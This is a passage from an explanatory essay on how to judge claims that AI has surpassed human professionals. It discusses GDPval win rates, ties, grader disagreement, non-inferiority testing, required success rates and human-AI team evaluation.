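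Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original study, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as or better than the professional's. The paper also describes models as matching or beating the experts in "just over half the tasks", so its own text disagrees about which side of the line AI was on. The result soon became much clearer. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gave these rates of wins or ties:

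| Model | Wins or ties against professionals |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

Professionals won only 15.1% of comparisons against GPT-5.5, so the model won more often than it lost unless about 70% or more of the comparisons were ties. By this rule, AI passed experienced professionals on tasks of this kind between autumn 2025 and April 2026.

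Newer figures use a different method. In July OpenAI gave results only for GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. In September it left GDPval out of its launch materials for GPT-6 Astra. TechRepublic noted the omission in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* and thought it odd, because OpenAI was presenting the model as the start of an era of artificial general intelligence, which the company defines as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work.

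GDPval-AA uses the same 220 tasks but compares the models' work in pairs to calculate Elo ratings. Its second version put human experts at roughly 1,000, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. GPT-5.5's rating of 1,494 would mean an expected score of about 95% against the experts. That is ten points above its 84.9% on the original measure, even though Elo counts a tie as half a win. The gap may come from different graders, different tools or the use of matches between models, so the two sets of results don't form a single trend. The current version fixes its scale to an AI model instead, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, so readers can no longer tell from a rating alone how a model compares with people.

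### Why winning half the time is not equal accuracy

Suppose a professional's work is correct 95% of the time and a model's 80% of the time, with unrelated mistakes. Graders choose the correct one when only one is correct. When both or neither are, they prefer the model's work 60% of the time because it looks better. The model then wins

0.80 × 0.05 + 0.60 × (0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20) ≈ 0.50

or half of all comparisons, although it makes four times as many mistakes.

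Presentation may well affect GDPval scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons for plain text, 46% for PDFs and 48% for slides. Different occupations produce different kinds of files, so layout may not explain the whole gap. But Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude did especially well on appearance, while GPT-5 did best on accuracy.

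Counting ties as successes also favours AI. If a fifth of comparisons between two equally good workers end in a tie, each worker wins or ties 60% of the time. The fair threshold is then 60%, or 50% if a tie counts as half a win. The public GDPval leaderboard reports both wins alone and wins plus ties, according to Epoch AI. Anyone claiming a crossover should state which measure they are using.

Graders often disagree, which pulls results towards 50%. Two of GDPval's human graders agreed 71% of the time. Ignoring ties, they would agree that often if each picked the better work about 82% of the time. A model whose work was always worse would still win about 18% of comparisons.

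Work that loses to a professional's can still be useful. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing work, they rated about 29% of it bad or catastrophic, about half acceptable but weaker than the professional's, and 23% better. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value AI produces per unit of energy, nevertheless counts a win or tie as success and a loss as failure. It also uses an AI model as the judge, and in a check of three such judges, pairs of them agreed on 72% to 77% of comparisons.

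GDPval is good evidence that AI given a full written brief can produce work that experts prefer. It doesn't test whether AI can find out what the client wants, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the instructions to less than half their length.

### How large a lead has to be

Any rule that compares scores also has to allow for chance. Suppose a person gets 80 of 100 tasks right and a model gets 85 of another 100 right, with every result independent. The standard error of the difference is

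√(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 100 + 0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.0536

or about 5.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the model's lead runs from about −5.5 to +15.5 points. It includes zero, so the test hasn't shown that the model is better. For a 5-point lead to count as statistically significant, each side would need about 440 tasks.

A buyer may only need to know that the model is not much worse, especially if it is cheaper. A non-inferiority test checks this. The buyer first chooses a margin, the largest shortfall that would be acceptable, and then calculates a lower bound for the lead. With one-sided 95% confidence, the bound is

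5 − 1.645 × 5.36 ≈ −3.8 points

The model passes with a margin of 5 points, because the data make a shortfall of more than 3.8 points unlikely, but it fails with a margin of 3 points. Researchers should choose the margin before they see the results, so that they can't pick one that gives the answer they want.

This test is much better than declaring parity whenever a study finds no significant difference. Under that rule, a smaller study makes it easier to conclude that AI has reached human level, because small samples often miss real gaps. For example, if a person gets eight of ten tasks right and a model gets five, the 30-point gap isn't statistically significant.

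A margin in percentage points can be far too generous for tasks people rarely get wrong. If people succeed 99% of the time, a system that succeeds 94% of the time is within a 5-point margin, even though it fails six times as often. For these tasks, the margin should limit the ratio of the system's failure rate to the human failure rate.

The calculation changes if the person and the model do the same 100 tasks. Tasks that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the lead, so its uncertainty depends on the tasks that only one of them gets right. If the model alone gets b tasks right and the person alone gets c right, the standard error on n tasks is

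√(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

All four rows of the table have the same scores, 85% for the model and 80% for the person.

| Only the model is right | Only the person is right | Standard error | Lower bound for the model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tasks | 0 tasks | 2.2 points | +1.4 points |
| 10 tasks | 5 tasks | 3.8 points | −1.3 points |
| 17 tasks | 12 tasks | 5.4 points | −3.8 points |
| 20 tasks | 15 tasks | 5.9 points | −4.7 points |

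In the first row, the same 5-point lead is enough to show that the model is better, at one-sided 95% confidence. The third row shows the expected result if the model's mistakes are unrelated to people's, which is the same as the result from separate sets of tasks. Using the same tasks therefore makes the comparison more precise only if people and AI tend to fail on the same ones. On Kelly and colleagues' simple questions, models tended to do worse where people did better, which is closer to the last row.

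The calculation so far compares the model with one person, but a claim about accountants or doctors in general also has to allow for differences between them. Suppose a dozen people split the 100 tasks, about eight each, and their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 points. Their 100 answers then provide only about as much information as 49 independent ones. If the model does a separate set of tasks, the standard error rises to 6.7 points and the lower bound falls to −6.1, so the model no longer passes with a margin of 5.

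Adding tasks can't solve this problem. Even if all twelve people answered an unlimited number of questions, their average would have a standard error of 15 ÷ √12, or 4.3 points, because another dozen people might be better or worse. A 5-point lead would still not be significant. A dozen people can be enough to establish a much larger lead, though. Barton's twelve accountants varied far more than this, but AI's final lead over them was about 63 points.

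### The success rate a job requires

Someone deciding whether to give a job to AI may not need it to match people. Thomas Kwa, of METR, notes that a 50% time horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can hand over every shorter task. Some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, particularly when mistakes are serious and hard to detect.

Checking can lower the bar a great deal. Patwardhan and colleagues consider an expert who tries a model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. If M is the model's time, R the review time, H the time the expert would need alone and w the share of usable results, the expected time is

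M + R + (1 − w)H

This saves time when w is greater than (M + R) ÷ H. On GDPval tasks, the expert needed 404 minutes to do the work alone and about 109 to review the model's output, and GPT-5 took about five minutes, so the break-even success rate is 28%. Patwardhan and colleagues treated GPT-5's 39% win rate as the share of usable results and estimated that the expert would work 1.12 times as fast with the model as without it. GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, would have slowed the expert down.

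This assumes that the reviewer catches every serious mistake. If nobody checks the work, the cost of mistakes sets the bar. Let p be the model's success rate, f the person's failure rate, S the saving in labour from using the model, and L the cost of a mistake. Using the model pays if

p > 1 − f − S ÷ L

The average GDPval task costs $361 in expert wages, and GPT-5 did it for less than a dollar, so the saving, S, is about $360. The table uses an assumed human failure rate of 1%.

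| Cost of a mistake nobody catches | Success rate the model needs |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | 63% |
| $10,000 | 95.4% |
| $36,000 | 98% |
| $1 million | just under 99% |

When mistakes do little harm, a model can be far less accurate than a person and still be worth using. As mistakes become more harmful, the accuracy it needs rises towards the person's 99%. The required accuracy is higher still if the model's mistakes do more damage than a person's, for example because thousands of companies use the same model and it makes the same mistake for all of them. If each mistake did five times as much damage as a person's, the required accuracy would approach 99.8% where mistakes are very serious.

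The formula also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losses as catastrophic (harmful or dangerously wrong), such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Since GPT-5 lost about six comparisons in ten, it made catastrophic mistakes on roughly 2% of all tasks. If nobody caught them, these mistakes would wipe out the average saving if they cost more than about $20,000 each. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates leave out this cost. They didn't measure how often the professionals made catastrophic mistakes, so the comparison with people is incomplete.

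Someone who will use a system for the same job every day needs to know not only its average success rate but also how often it succeeds on every one of several attempts at the same task. Burnell and colleagues similarly say that their own proposal, ranking a system's mental abilities, can't replace testing the system on the work it will do.

### Objections to human level as a yardstick

One objection to all the rules that compare AI with people is that few of AI's effects depend on whether it has reached human level. If AI could test thousands of ideas cheaply, it could transform scientific research while remaining worse than people at choosing which questions to ask. It could also beat most people at a job and still be too unreliable to do it unsupervised. Someone worried about a particular effect should therefore test the abilities that would produce it.

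This is right about forecasts of AI's effects, but some decisions are choices between a person and a machine. A regulator deciding whether to allow driverless taxis needs to know how often human drivers crash to tell whether a ban would prevent injuries or cause them.

*Position* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) objects that comparing AI with people encourages developers to replace people. It proposes that researchers instead measure how much people achieve with AI. Tests of AI working alone give little credit for asking a useful question, admitting uncertainty or helping someone learn, and they can miss risks that arise only when a person misuses a system.

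A more accurate model doesn't always make a better human-AI team. Suppose an AI system is right 90% of the time, a person is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the person always recognises the right answer when either of them has it, together they are right 98% of the time. If the person chooses between their answers at random, they are right only 85% of the time, and the AI would do better alone. Kulveit and colleagues cite research by Bansal and colleagues in which maximising a model's accuracy could make the team less effective, because people found it harder to predict when the model would be wrong.

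As a first test, they propose comparing four ways of solving real software problems: a developer alone, AI alone, a developer and AI working together in real time, and a developer and AI taking turns. The researchers would measure how many problems each group solved, how often people rightly accepted or rejected the AI's suggestions, and whether working with AI improved or weakened people's own skills.

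Studies of this kind are slow and expensive, and the results depend on how good the participants are at using AI. Kulveit and colleagues reply that researchers can share infrastructure, have the same people work under several conditions, and use simulated people for early tests. They accept that simulations probably miss much of human fatigue, emotion and bias, so a system close to release would still need testing with real people. They also accept that AI needs to be tested on its own, especially for driving.

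Kulveit and colleagues make a convincing case for adding team tests. Their claim that solo benchmarks steer AI towards replacing people is harder to establish, because employers have their own reasons to want cheaper labour. Kulveit and colleagues themselves cite Anthropic figures showing that the share of AI use that helps people with a task, rather than doing it for them, rose from 47% in 2025 to 52%, while most benchmarks still tested AI alone.

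Team tests still need a human baseline. Unless the person and the AI are also tested alone, nobody can tell whether the team did better than either. On tasks that AI always gets right alone, a team test may have nothing left to measure, as in Barton's accounting study.

### What a crossover claim should state

Developers already have a model for reporting this sort of evidence. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard, written in consultation with 23 experts, for tests of whether AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It covers how many questions the test had, who the human participants were and how the researchers recruited them, how the human test differed from the AI's, and how many times the model ran. It also covers what result would have disproved the conclusion and whether the researchers specified that result in advance.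 Nearly all of this applies just as well to a claim that AI has surpassed accountants.

A crossover claim needs at least the seven details below. The example is invented, and its numbers come from the second row of the earlier table on shared tasks.

| Detail | Example of an adequate statement |
|---|---|
| Task set | 100 month-end closes, drawn at random from the work of 40 small companies, with an independently checked answer key |
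| People | 100 licensed accountants with at least three years' experience, each doing one of the tasks |
| Conditions | The same files and instructions for people and AI, eight hours per task, no AI tools for people, and a bonus for accuracy |
| Statistic | Share of tasks fully correct on the first attempt: 85% for the model and 80% for the accountants |
| Margin | No more than 5 points worse, chosen in advance; the lower bound for the model's lead was −1.3 points |
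| Reliability | The model got 76% of tasks right on all four attempts; nobody measured this for the accountants |
| Date | Tests in December 2026, with the exact version of the model |

This evidence would support the claim that the model was not much worse than the average accountant working alone on these tasks, but it would not show that the model was better or reliable enough to use without checking.
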